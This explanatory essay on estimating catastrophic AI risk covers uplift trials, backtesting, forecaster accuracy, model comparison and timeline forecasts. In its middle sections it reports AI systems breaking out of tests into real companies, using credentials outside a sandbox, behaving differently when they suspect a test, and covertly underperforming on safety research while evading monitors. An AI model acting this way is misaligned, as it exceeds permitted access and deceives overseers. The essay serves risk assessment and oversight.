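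In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026) took more care to define a positive result in advance. They asked non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks in a controlled exercise. Some used AI from the start, some used only public tools, and some wrote a plan without AI, then revised it with AI. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

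In all four areas, the AI system sometimes gave instructions rated as expert-level in the evaluation. But the researchers confirmed a material improvement in the plans only in the radiological area. A modeller who inferred uplift from the quality of the system's answers would have overestimated it in the other three. The radiological result needs to be replicated, because a study that tests four areas separately at the usual 5 percent level has about a 19 percent chance of at least one false positive. Someone with a better plan would also still be far from having a working weapon.

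A trial of how much AI helps hackers can go out of date quickly. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a RAND study commissioned by the UK government's AI Security Institute, had 157 people attempt security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. AI made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges even with its help. By June, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) had compared those participants with AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves. It concluded that the AI of April 2026 made hacking abilities much more widely available than the AI of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. A model that took its estimate of uplift from the trial would have been out of date within months, partly because the trial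 measured how well people used AI, and attackers could now leave most of the work to it.

### Backtesting against the attacks of autumn 2026

Backtesting means comparing a model's predictions with events that have already happened. It works better for cybercrime than for most other risks because attacks are common. Murray and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage while the yearly figures show no change, and note that a review would then be easy. If the figures are good enough to show such a rise, its absence should count against the model.

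This rule is much less useful for rare events. If AI raised the chance of a catastrophic attack from 0.1 to 1 percent a year, the chance of three years without one would fall only from 99.7 to 97 percent. A model that predicted this tenfold rise could therefore be right even if no such attack happened in those years.

Ordinary attacks did rise in autumn 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI tools, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). At that rate, the full month would bring about 1,600 reports, at least eight times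 the monthly figure in the spring.

The cyber models had predicted a smaller increase, at least when AI supplied the estimates in place of human experts. For the ransomware attack on smaller firms, the most likely yearly damage rose to just under twice the baseline, even with a system that solves the hardest test tasks. The human experts expected more, in some cases over ten times the baseline. The Japanese figures look closer to the human experts' estimates.

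These figures are at best a rough match for the model's estimate, because they count reports of many kinds of breach, while the model estimates the damage from one kind of ransomware attack. A breach at one supplier may lead many of its customers to file reports, and 16 days in one country is a small sample. Jackson and colleagues also warn that sources vary widely in how they report harm, which makes backtesting difficult even where records exist. The figures support the direction of the models' prediction and give modellers reason to suspect that the simulated experts were too cautious, but they don't provide a corrected estimate.

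The British centre also described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. That fits the modellers' decision to concentrate on familiar kinds of attack, at least for everyday crime. It is much weaker evidence about attacks that could kill people, because none of the reported attacks was of that kind.

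These figures don't show how many attacks AI caused. Reports often record an attack but not the tools the attacker used. Databases of software flaws typically don't record AI's role, even when other sources confirm it.

Knowing that an attacker used AI wouldn't be enough either. Suppose there are 800 attacks in a month, and attackers used AI in 600 of them. If none of those 600 would have happened without AI, it quadrupled the number of attacks, from 200 to 800. If half of them would have happened anyway, there would have been 500 attacks without AI, so it increased the number by only 60 percent. As AI becomes a routine tool, there will be fewer attacks without it to compare with. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may then be able to measure uplift only by running trials.

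### Near misses

Events that stop short of catastrophe can test the early steps of a scenario. In 2026, Anthropic's AI systems broke into real organisations during security tests. Meta confirmed a case of its own, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and so did Google, according to the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). Similar failures at three companies make it less likely that the cause was one company's training methods.

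In the third route of the release model, the system escapes its operators' control. The modellers gave the system a 0.2 chance of trying to get out during the year and its isolation a 0.25 chance of failing, so an attempt should get past the isolation in 5 percent of years. Twenty comparable systems, each running for a year, should produce one such event on average. If they produced four, the modellers would have good reason to doubt their figures, which imply only about a 2 percent chance of four or more.

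To use the real cases this way, the board would need to know how many systems and tests had run without an incident. It would also need companies to report their failures. Workshop participants pointed to NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation safety problems, which began because companies were reluctant to share data directly with regulators.

Even a complete record would test only the steps that incidents reached. Four systems that escaped and did little damage would show that isolation is weak, but would provide less evidence about how well monitors and staff cope with a system trying to do serious harm. Managers may also take the defence that held as proof of safety, when a slightly different incident would have got past it.

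### Forecasts of smaller events

The experts who supply a model's numbers can also predict results that will be known sooner. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the 2025 laboratory trial. The table shows the median predicted share of novices who would complete the three core tasks.

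| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters expected too much from both the novices and AI. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, were the least accurate. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain, but it is a reason not to rely on specialists' guesses alone when choosing a risk model's inputs.

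The survey's forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Their median was 0.3 percent before they saw the trial's results and 0.2 percent afterwards. When they imagined a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, their median rose to 0.7 percent, a little over double the original figure. They therefore expected a large change in this component to cause a much smaller change in the total. That seems plausible, since an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill, but nobody has tested the link.

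Most forecasters, by contrast, underestimated the speed of AI progress. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd expected faster progress than most, but he had predicted that AI systems would score 32 percent by the end of the year on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and they had reached 94 percent by September.

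Superforecasters did best at predicting the laboratory trial but were among the worst at predicting AI progress. A good record on one input to a risk model doesn't guarantee a good record on another, so modellers should score each kind of input separately. However, Todd's result comes from a single burst of progress, and forecasters who missed it would have got many related questions wrong together.

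The cyber models are partly protected from this error, because their experts estimated what would happen at a given level of AI ability, not when AI would reach it. The board has to consider timing, because its limit covers the next 12 months. Suppose the risk of an infrastructure attack is 0.1 percent a month now and will be 0.3 percent a month once AI reaches a certain level. If AI takes nine months to reach that level, the risk for the year is about 1.8 percent. If it takes three, the risk is about 3 percent.

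### Tests that the AI system recognises

Many of a risk model's inputs come from tests of the AI system, and these tests are weaker evidence if the system can tell it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's tests of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 percent of cases, the system considered that it might be in a test of its alignment.

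Good test results are harder to interpret when a system may suspect that it is being tested. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports results from a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the system. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. The new system may behave better, but it also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested. Anthropic accepts that this makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

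A board learns very little about how a system behaves in ordinary use from test runs in which the system suspects it is being tested. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 runs, a system suspects a test in 960 and behaves well in all of them, but misbehaves in four of the other 40. Its overall rate of misbehavior is 0.4 percent, but the rate when it suspects nothing is 10 percent. Because that second figure rests on only 40 runs, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 3 to 24 percent.

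Suspecting a test doesn't always make a system behave better. In the Mythos 5 incident, the system wrote that its targets were simulated and attacked them anyway, so some tests may make a system look more dangerous than it would be elsewhere. Evaluators have to measure the effect of suspicion in each case, for example by comparing runs in which the system writes that it suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't. This comparison fails if the system has suspicions it doesn't write down.

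Tests of ability have a related weakness, because a system can underperform without disclosing it. OpenAI found in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items in matched coding tasks when the work looked like safety research, and about 16 percent when it looked like research to make AI more capable. The system didn't disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The drop was associated with the system's ethical doubts about the work, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. If a system did the same in a test of its hacking ability, the modellers would underestimate the risk.

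### What happened to the Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers once also had to estimate the risk of disasters they had hardly ever seen. For the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, a committee led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen used event trees and fault trees to trace how accidents might unfold at American power plants. The committee estimated the chance of a complete core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

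A panel of the American Physical Society soon objected that the study's estimates of deaths covered only the first 24 hours after an accident, although radiation can cause cancers years later. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had "greatly understated" the uncertainties in its probabilities. The Commission accepted many of the criticisms and in January 1979 withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

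Two months after the Commission distanced itself from the study, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The study had found that a small break was more likely than a large one to cause a loss of coolant, and that analysts had to allow for operators' mistakes. At Three Mile Island, a small leak started the loss of coolant, and the operators' response turned it into a partial meltdown. The accident therefore supported important parts of the study's structure. The Commission later changed its policy, and in the 1990s every American nuclear plant submitted a probabilistic risk assessment.

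The accident did much less to settle the overall probability. At the study's rate, 500 years of reactor operation, to take a round number, would have about a 2.5 percent chance of including a complete meltdown. But Three Mile Island was a partial meltdown, so the rate didn't quite apply to it. Even after an accident and several more years of data, experts still disagreed widely. In 1982 one analysis found that the study's probabilities were too low, and a nuclear industry institute replied that the new analysis's own figures were too high by a factor of 30.

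The study also shows how modellers can consider a route to catastrophe and still dismiss it too easily. It mentioned tsunamis but treated the risk as negligible, because designers had to build coastal plants to withstand the largest waves they could expect. In 2011 a tsunami overwhelmed the defences of the Fukushima plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The study covered only American plants, so it made no prediction about Fukushima, but a modeller who gives theft of an AI system a probability near zero because company policy requires strong security is reasoning the same way.

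The comparison with AI has limits. Analysts can list a reactor's possible failures far more fully than those of a general-purpose AI system, and reactors don't have opponents who study the safety analysis and change their methods. Three Mile Island warned the industry without causing any immediate deaths, and AI-enabled hacking may provide similar warnings, but a permanent loss of control would leave nobody able to correct the risk model afterwards. Reactor analysts also had decades to improve their estimates while the plants they studied kept running, whereas newer AI systems had overtaken the ones in the 2025 laboratory trial before its results came out.

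## Comparing models that disagree

Suppose the safety board's own modellers estimate a 3 percent chance of catastrophe from a release, and a second team models the same release and estimates 12 percent. The board's limit is 5 percent, so the estimates fall on either side of it. Before asking which team is right, the board should check that both teams answered the same question.

### Making two estimates comparable

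Two estimates are comparable if they cover the same harm over the same period, assume the same policies and serve the same decision. A difference in any one of these can account for the whole gap between them. A constant risk of 3 percent a year comes to 11.5 percent over four years, so a team that reports 11.5 percent may disagree with one that reports 3 percent only about how far ahead to look. Alternatively, the team with the higher estimate may have left out the company's monitoring or assumed that anyone could download the system.

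Definitions of harm vary even among official documents. California's law counts events that kill more than 50 people, while xAI's 2025 safety framework counts malicious uses that kill more than 100, according to Jackson and colleagues' paper on cyber thresholds. Both also count $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 70 people and did little other damage would be a catastrophe under California's law but not under xAI's framework.

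Baselines are easier to overlook. The same paper found that most company frameworks compare a new AI system with existing AI systems instead of with a world without AI. If five successive releases each add one percentage point to the yearly risk, each increase looks small, but together they add five points. The board's two teams could both be right if 12 percent is the total risk and 3 percent is what this release adds.

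Estimates can also look closer than they are when they are for different questions. Carlsmith's 5 percent is close to the 6.25 percent from the survival stories, but the two figures cover different periods and harms.

*Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper on podcast debates about AI risk, sorts the disagreements into definitional, factual, causal and moral. The board can remove definitional disagreements by giving both teams its purpose statement. Evidence can help with the factual and causal ones. No risk model can settle a moral disagreement, such as one about how bad it would be for humanity to lose control of AI without anyone dying.

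### A scenario model and a Bayesian network

The two leading proposals for modelling AI-enabled attacks estimate different quantities. The scenario-based method of Murray and colleagues estimates the yearly damage from one kind of attack, while the Bayesian network that Jackson and colleagues propose would estimate the probability that AI has raised cyber risk above a threshold.

Their sample threshold is that AI changes attackers' methods so much that defenders can't keep up, or changes the threat landscape rapidly or dramatically. They break this down into measurable variables. In their phishing example, these include how well AI writes and how good the target's email filter is, and the final variable is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

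A small network with invented numbers shows how this works. There is a 50 percent chance that a phishing message is of expert quality and a 20 percent chance that the target's filter is weak. Employees open 40 percent of expert messages if the filter is weak and 10 percent if it is strong. For ordinary messages, the figures are 20 and 2 percent. The chance that an employee opens a message is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.108

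or about 11 percent. If AI starts writing every message at expert quality, this rises to 16 percent. An analyst can also reason backwards. Once an employee has opened a message, the probability that the filter was weak goes up from 20 to about 56 percent.

Because the network includes defences, the model can use evidence about both attack and defence. In a 2024 experiment cited by Jackson and colleagues, an automated AI tool got people to click on 54 percent of its phishing messages, about the same as human experts and more than the 12 percent for ordinary phishing. But the same study found that an AI system could detect 97 percent of phishing messages with no false alarms. A modeller who considered only the attack results would judge the danger to be much greater.

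The drawback is that the network can need many probabilities. A variable with ten yes-or-no influences needs a separate probability for each of their 1,024 combinations. Where data are scarce, modellers can treat an expert's opinion as a number of imaginary cases. For example, if an expert says 30 percent, with confidence worth 20 cases, modellers count 6 successes out of 20. If 10 real cases then include 6 successes, the estimate becomes 12 out of 30, or 40 percent.

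| | Scenario-based model | Bayesian network for a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What it represents | One kind of attack, step by step, with the number of attackers and the damage | The influences on whether risk has crossed a threshold, including defences |
| What it needs | Past figures for a baseline, and experts' estimates of what AI changes at each step | Probabilities for every combination of influences, and regular updates |
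| What it answers better | Which step of this attack should a safeguard block? | How much closer to the threshold has new evidence brought us? |

The two approaches overlap, since the cyber models built with the scenario-based method also use Bayesian networks for their calculations. A bigger difference is that those models have produced numbers, whereas Jackson and colleagues have built only small illustrative networks. They acknowledge that nobody has a standard method for converting the results of AI tests into the probabilities a network needs. A board can already get some help from the scenario-based models in choosing a safeguard against ransomware, but it can't yet get a reliable answer from either approach about whether its total risk exceeds 5 percent.

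### Averaging several models

Different questions may call for different risk models, and a single risk may also merit several models. Jackson and colleagues argue in a workshop paper that comparing models with different structures shows which assumptions most affect the result. They also suggest combining the results by Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by its posterior probability, a measure of how well it has predicted so far.

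*Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles* (Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues, 2005) applied the method to 48-hour temperature forecasts for the Pacific Northwest. Each set of five forecasts came from the same weather model, run with different estimates of the starting conditions. The observed temperature fell between the lowest and highest forecasts only 29 percent of the time. It would have done so about 67 percent of the time if the five forecasts had reflected the real uncertainty.

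To fix this, the researchers corrected each forecast for its usual bias and replaced it with a bell curve, whose width depended on recent errors. They then added the curves together:

p(y) = w₁g₁(y) + w₂g₂(y) + … + w₅g₅(y)

Here y is the temperature, each g is the curve around one forecast, and each w is that forecast's weight. The weights add up to 1 and depend on how accurate each forecast was over the previous few weeks. The combined forecast's typical error was 7 percent lower than the best single forecast's. A later weather study, *Calibrating Multimodel Forecast Ensembles with Exchangeable and Missing Members*, found that a combination can outperform each of its forecasting systems even when one of them is better than the others.

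Forecasters can recalculate these weights every day because they soon find out what the temperature was. The board has no record of outcomes to use in this way. If it gives its two models equal weight, the average is 7.5 percent and it can't release the system. To get the average down to 5 percent, it would have to give the lower estimate about 78 percent of the weight. If it started from equal weights, it would need 13 years without a catastrophe to get there, assuming that the risk stayed constant and each model gave a yearly figure. Modellers could instead score the models on smaller events, but a model that predicts those well may not predict catastrophes well.

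Averaging also can't correct an error that all the models share. Suppose three models put the risk of release at 3, 3.5 and 4 percent. Any weighted average of these is below the limit. But if all three leave out theft of the system, and theft adds an independent risk of 2.5 percent, the corrected totals run from 5.4 to 6.4 percent. Raftery and colleagues describe five temperature forecasts for one town. Two predicted about 11°C, three predicted about 18°C, and the observed temperature was outside that range. They allow for such misses by using past errors to set the width of their bell curves, but nobody has past errors for models of AI catastrophe.

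Models are likely to share assumptions because beliefs about AI tend to cluster. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters. Experts who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that we could always switch it off and that others overstate catastrophic risks. Those in the other cluster expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. Only about 10 percent of those invited replied, so the survey is a poor guide to how common each view is, but it is a good reason not to treat every model as independent evidence. If the board averaged four models from the first cluster, with estimates of 3 percent each, and one from the second, with an estimate of 12 percent, the result would be 4.8 percent. Giving each cluster equal weight would raise it to 7.5 percent.

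The board can still learn a lot from its two models without averaging them. It could put the second team's numbers into the first team's structure. If the first team's total only rises from 3 to 4 percent, most of the disagreement is about structure, and the teams should compare their lists of routes and defences before arguing about any probability.

### Agreement on size and agreement on ranking

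The two models may give different estimates of the risk and still support the same decision. Suppose the board can afford only one of its two safeguards, identity checks on customers or tighter security around its computers.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with neither safeguard | 3% | 12% |
| Risk with identity checks | 2.25% | 8% |
| Risk with tighter security | 2.75% | 10% |

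Identity checks reduce the risk more than the other safeguard under both models, so if the two cost about the same, the board can choose between them without knowing which model is right. The board still can't decide on a public release, because even with identity checks the risk is below 5 percent under one model and above it under the other.

Two models that rank safeguards the same way may still support different choices if the safeguards' costs differ. Identity checks reduce the annual risk by 0.5 percentage points more than tighter security does in the first model, and by 2 points more in the second. If a catastrophe would cost $1 billion, that extra reduction is worth $5 million a year in the first model and $20 million in the second. If identity checks cost $10 million a year more than tighter security, they are worth the extra cost only in the second model.

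Teams can also agree on the size of the risk but disagree about the ranking. Two teams might both report a total of 3 percent, one because it worries mostly about criminals attacking infrastructure and the other because it worries mostly about the system escaping control. The first team would choose identity checks and the second would choose tighter security. A board that compared only the totals would miss this disagreement.

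Two models can agree on a ranking and both be wrong. Adding theft to the board's original model reversed its ranking, so a second model that also left out theft would have made the board more confident in the wrong choice.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023 to find out why informed people disagree so much about AI. The participants were 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. All the worried participants were experts in relevant fields, while nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Both groups read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for the questions that divided them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

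At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.1 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25 percent. By the end, the medians were 0.12 and 20 percent, and many participants didn't attribute their change of mind to the arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's case well.

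The gap was much smaller when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics' median was then 30 percent and the worried group's was 40. The longer period probably doesn't account for all of this change. If the sceptics had spread their 30 percent evenly over the thousand years, a little over 2 percent would have fallen before 2100, which is nearly 20 times their 0.12 percent estimate for that period. The rest of the change must come from the wider definition of harm or from an expectation that the danger will come late. The sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group, although both groups thought AI would very probably outperform humans at most economically relevant thinking by 2100.

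A policymaker who averaged the two groups' estimates would have a further problem, because the choice of formula changes the answer by a factor of six. The ordinary average of 0.12 and 20 percent is about 10 percent. Some forecasters prefer to average the odds geometrically, by multiplying them and taking the square root, which gives a probability of 1.7 percent.

Researchers in other fields also rarely give up their theories after working with opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in such projects reported a change in belief, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. But those scholars could often run an experiment together, while the two groups arguing about AI had to rely mostly on reasoning about the future. The AI forecasts predate the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026,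 so either group might answer differently now.

### Scoring a question by how far it would move opinion

The institute looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates. It scores each question by its value of information, meaning how far a forecaster expects the answer to move her estimate.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction from AI at 3 percent. She thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an AI system will evade shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 12 percent, and otherwise she will lower it to 2 percent. In the simplest version of the score, the expected movement is

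0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 percentage points

Now suppose she is asked about an event that would raise her estimate to 50 percent, but she gives it only a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The expected movement is then only about 0.1 points. A question scores well if its answer would change her estimate substantially and she is unsure of the answer.

The institute also estimated how much the answer to a question would narrow the gap between two groups that disagree. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, the answer was expected to close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or 5 percent. The sceptics wanted to see such abilities demonstrated before they believed in the danger, while the worried group would be reassured if years went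 by without them.

Most of the other good questions mattered mainly to one group. The worried participants would learn most from questions about progress on alignment, and the sceptics from questions about lethal technologies or harmful power-seeking. Both groups also said they would be strongly influenced by whether their peers changed their minds. That may be sensible, but it makes agreement within a group weaker evidence, because its members may be following one another.

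A second study tested whether interviews could produce better questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each and promised $1,000 for the most valuable questions. Each person named events that would change their estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, with extinction defined as a population below 5,000. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their extinction estimate.

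The researchers compared 13 of these questions with ten popular ones from forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones, and the questions due to be answered by 2030 were nine times as informative on average. Scores were still low on a scale where learning whether AI caused extinction would score 100 percent. The best question, about AI causing large numbers of deaths and governments responding badly, scored 6.3 percent, and the best popular question scored 0.28 percent.

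The exact ratio is uncertain because only eight people scored the questions. They gave some of their forecasts in under a minute, and nobody yet knows whether they will change their minds as they predicted. Still, the method would help the board, which can ask both its teams before running a test how each result would change their estimates. If a good result in the staged escape attempts would bring the second team down from 12 to 4 percent and leave the first at 3, the test could settle the release decision. If it would only bring the second team down to 11 percent, the board should look for a better test.

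### One model for the whole argument

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project tried to bring together the competing arguments about AI catastrophe, first by mapping them and later by building an interactive model around Carlsmith's chain of premises. Users can enter their own probabilities and see how the overall probability changes. The model represents disagreement between experts separately from each expert's own uncertainty, because one expert may answer 15 percent and another 80 percent to the same question.

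Models of AI risk are hard to compare when they define advanced AI differently. Some forecasters define it by its effect on the economy, others by its score on a set of tests, and Carlsmith by its ability to plan and to understand power. If a model depends on when AI will be able to plan a takeover, we can't simply plug in a forecast of when AI will pass the tests.

Some of Carlsmith's premises also covered very different worlds. Alignment might be hard, yet some developers might manage it, and their systems could help defend against misaligned ones. A forecaster estimating the chance of serious damage has to consider worlds with and without such defenders, then combine the results. People who discussed the model suggested splitting the alignment premise into one about how likely developers are to build misaligned systems and another about how hard it is to build aligned ones. They also found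 that the premise involving $1 trillion of damage didn't fit a takeover in which AI gains power legally and quietly.

The modellers couldn't count the arguments on each side either, because many arguments rest on the same assumptions. Some objections also don't apply to any one step in a chain of events. A sceptic may find no flaw in any particular step but think that long, abstract arguments about the future are usually wrong. The discussion group suggested giving this general doubt the same weight as the detailed model. To use invented figures, an estimate of 1 percent from the general doubt and 10 percent from the model would average to 5.5 percent. Equal weighting is a judgment here too, not based on a record of past predictions.

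The modellers had reason to think that a shared model could help opponents agree. Oil companies, environmental groups and government agencies had argued for decades about what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. After analysts introduced a model that focused the debate on specific assumptions and options, 20 of 22 organisations supported the same plan. But the organisations were choosing between known options for platforms they could inspect. The board's choice between two safeguards resembles that case much more than a debate about whether AI will end humanity does.

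## Revising a model when the evidence changes

The safety board's modellers build the model on what they know when they start, and some of it soon goes out of date. A rival may release a stronger AI system, or criminals may find a new way into power grids. If the modellers didn't record which numbers depended on the old facts, they have to search the whole model for those numbers. A team with another release to assess will be tempted to leave the model unchanged.

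### A record of assumptions

Jackson and colleagues think that keeping track of a risk model's assumptions is more manageable than testing its predictions against outcomes. They want modellers to record the assumptions behind each parameter, the evidence for them, and how confident the modellers are. The record is more useful if it also states what would overturn each assumption and who is watching for it. For the release model, it might include these invented entries:

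| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence | What would overturn it | Who watches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals need skilled people to attack a power grid, even with AI | Past attacks, and tests of last year's AI systems | Medium | An AI agent completes a whole attack in a test | An analyst who reads threat reports |
| Monitors miss a quarter of escape attempts | The staff's judgment | Low | A much higher miss rate in staged attempts | The security team |
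| Only the company runs the system | The release plan | High | A theft, or a decision to offer downloads | The board's secretary |
| AI improves at last year's pace for the next 12 months | Trends in test scores | Low | A much stronger system from any developer | An outside reviewer |

Writing down beforehand what would overturn an assumption makes the evidence harder to explain away. But the people listed in the last column can't do their job without access to that evidence. The company has the logs of how customers use its system, while security firms and governments have many of the reports of new attacks.

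Keeping a model up to date gets little attention. Ziosi and colleagues left monitoring, review and record-keeping out of their long survey of open problems to keep its scope manageable.

### Fixed dates or events

The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop generally agreed that new evidence should trigger an update to a risk model and that a fixed schedule alone isn't enough, but they didn't agree on how often to update. A much stronger AI system, a new kind of attack, a surprising test result or a failed assumption would each be a reason to revise the model.

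A model revised on a fixed schedule can become outdated between revisions. METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *METR time horizons now 10x year* describes a period in which the horizon doubled about every 3.5 months, which is nearly elevenfold growth in a year. At that rate, a company that revised its model every January could be relying by the end of December on tests of systems with less than a tenth of the current horizon.

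Revising a model only after certain events can also miss gradual change. Suppose a company revises its risk model whenever a new system scores at least 20 percent higher on a hacking test than the previous one. Six successive releases that each score 15 percent higher would never trigger a revision, though together they would more than double the score. The company should instead compare each new system with the one it had when it last revised the model. A fixed revision date is still useful as a backstop, because some changes are too gradual for anyone to call them an event.

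The timing of a new risk assessment also matters, because a company that waited until public release would miss the period when its own staff were already using the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that the law require a new assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally. Eli Lifland (2026) supports this proposal in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

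### Parameters, structure and giving up

The smallest revision is to change a parameter. When METR's data showed time horizons doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven, a forecaster could update the doubling time and rerun the same model.

Some evidence can only be handled by changing the model's structure. A model of hacking might include a step in which a criminal follows an AI system's advice. If AI agents start to carry out attacks themselves, that step no longer happens, and adjusting its probability won't make the model describe the new situation. Modellers may still prefer to adjust a parameter because it is less work, and in a model with many parameters they can usually find one that makes the result look reasonable. When Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5 to over 10 percent, readers couldn't tell whether he had changed the structure of his model or only its parameters.

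Modellers should give up a model when they can no longer measure the quantity it depends on, or when its central idea has failed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works with Lifland at the AI Futures Project, worried in 2025 that METR would stop measuring time horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost much more to build and test on people. A forecast based on time horizons would then have no new data.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought scientists were entitled to protect a central idea by changing the assumptions around it, as long as the changes led to new predictions and some of them came true. When Uranus strayed from its expected orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet. They calculated where it should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune there. Lakatos also imagined an astronomer who fails to find such a planet, blames a cloud of dust for hiding it, then fails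 to find the cloud and blames a magnetic field. He called research "degenerating" when each change only explains away the last failure.

Lakatos wrote about long research programmes, and he set no deadline for abandoning one because a degenerating programme can recover. The board therefore can't use his test to decide when to discard a risk model. But after any revision, it can usefully ask the modellers what they now expect to see that they didn't expect before.

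### The AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The project considered that date plausible but didn't give it as its median. It supported the story with a model of AI timelines, whose revisions are unusually well documented. The model forecasts capabilities, so it supplies only one input to a risk model.

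The model estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", which does the work of human coders about 30 times as fast and as cheaply. The simpler of its two versions starts from METR's time horizon at an 80 percent success rate, which was 15 minutes in early 2025. In the median case, the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The forecasters gave roughly 40 percent probability to steady doubling and another 40 percent to each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the one before. They then chose a horizon long enough for a superhuman coder, which one forecaster set at 1.5 months of work and Lifland set at ten years. Finally, they shortened the estimated time to allow for AI speeding up AI research.

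That June, the writer titotal, a computational physicist, attacked the model's structure in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The main target was the faster curve. Its doublings get shorter so quickly that even an endless series of them takes a limited time:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value. On this curve, raising the required horizon from 1.5 months to ten years of work adds about eight months to the forecast, before accounting for faster research. With steady doubling, it would add about 28 months. When a reader changed the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median was 2035.

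The forecasters gave no range of uncertainty for the 10 percent figure, and the data couldn't determine it. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted closely, but one predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was already 66 percent faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters put the gain from AI tools at only 3 to 30 percent. In the more elaborate version of the model, the write-up fitted a curve to scores on a set of research tasks, but the code used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. titotal first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word because a table in the write-up did list those dates.

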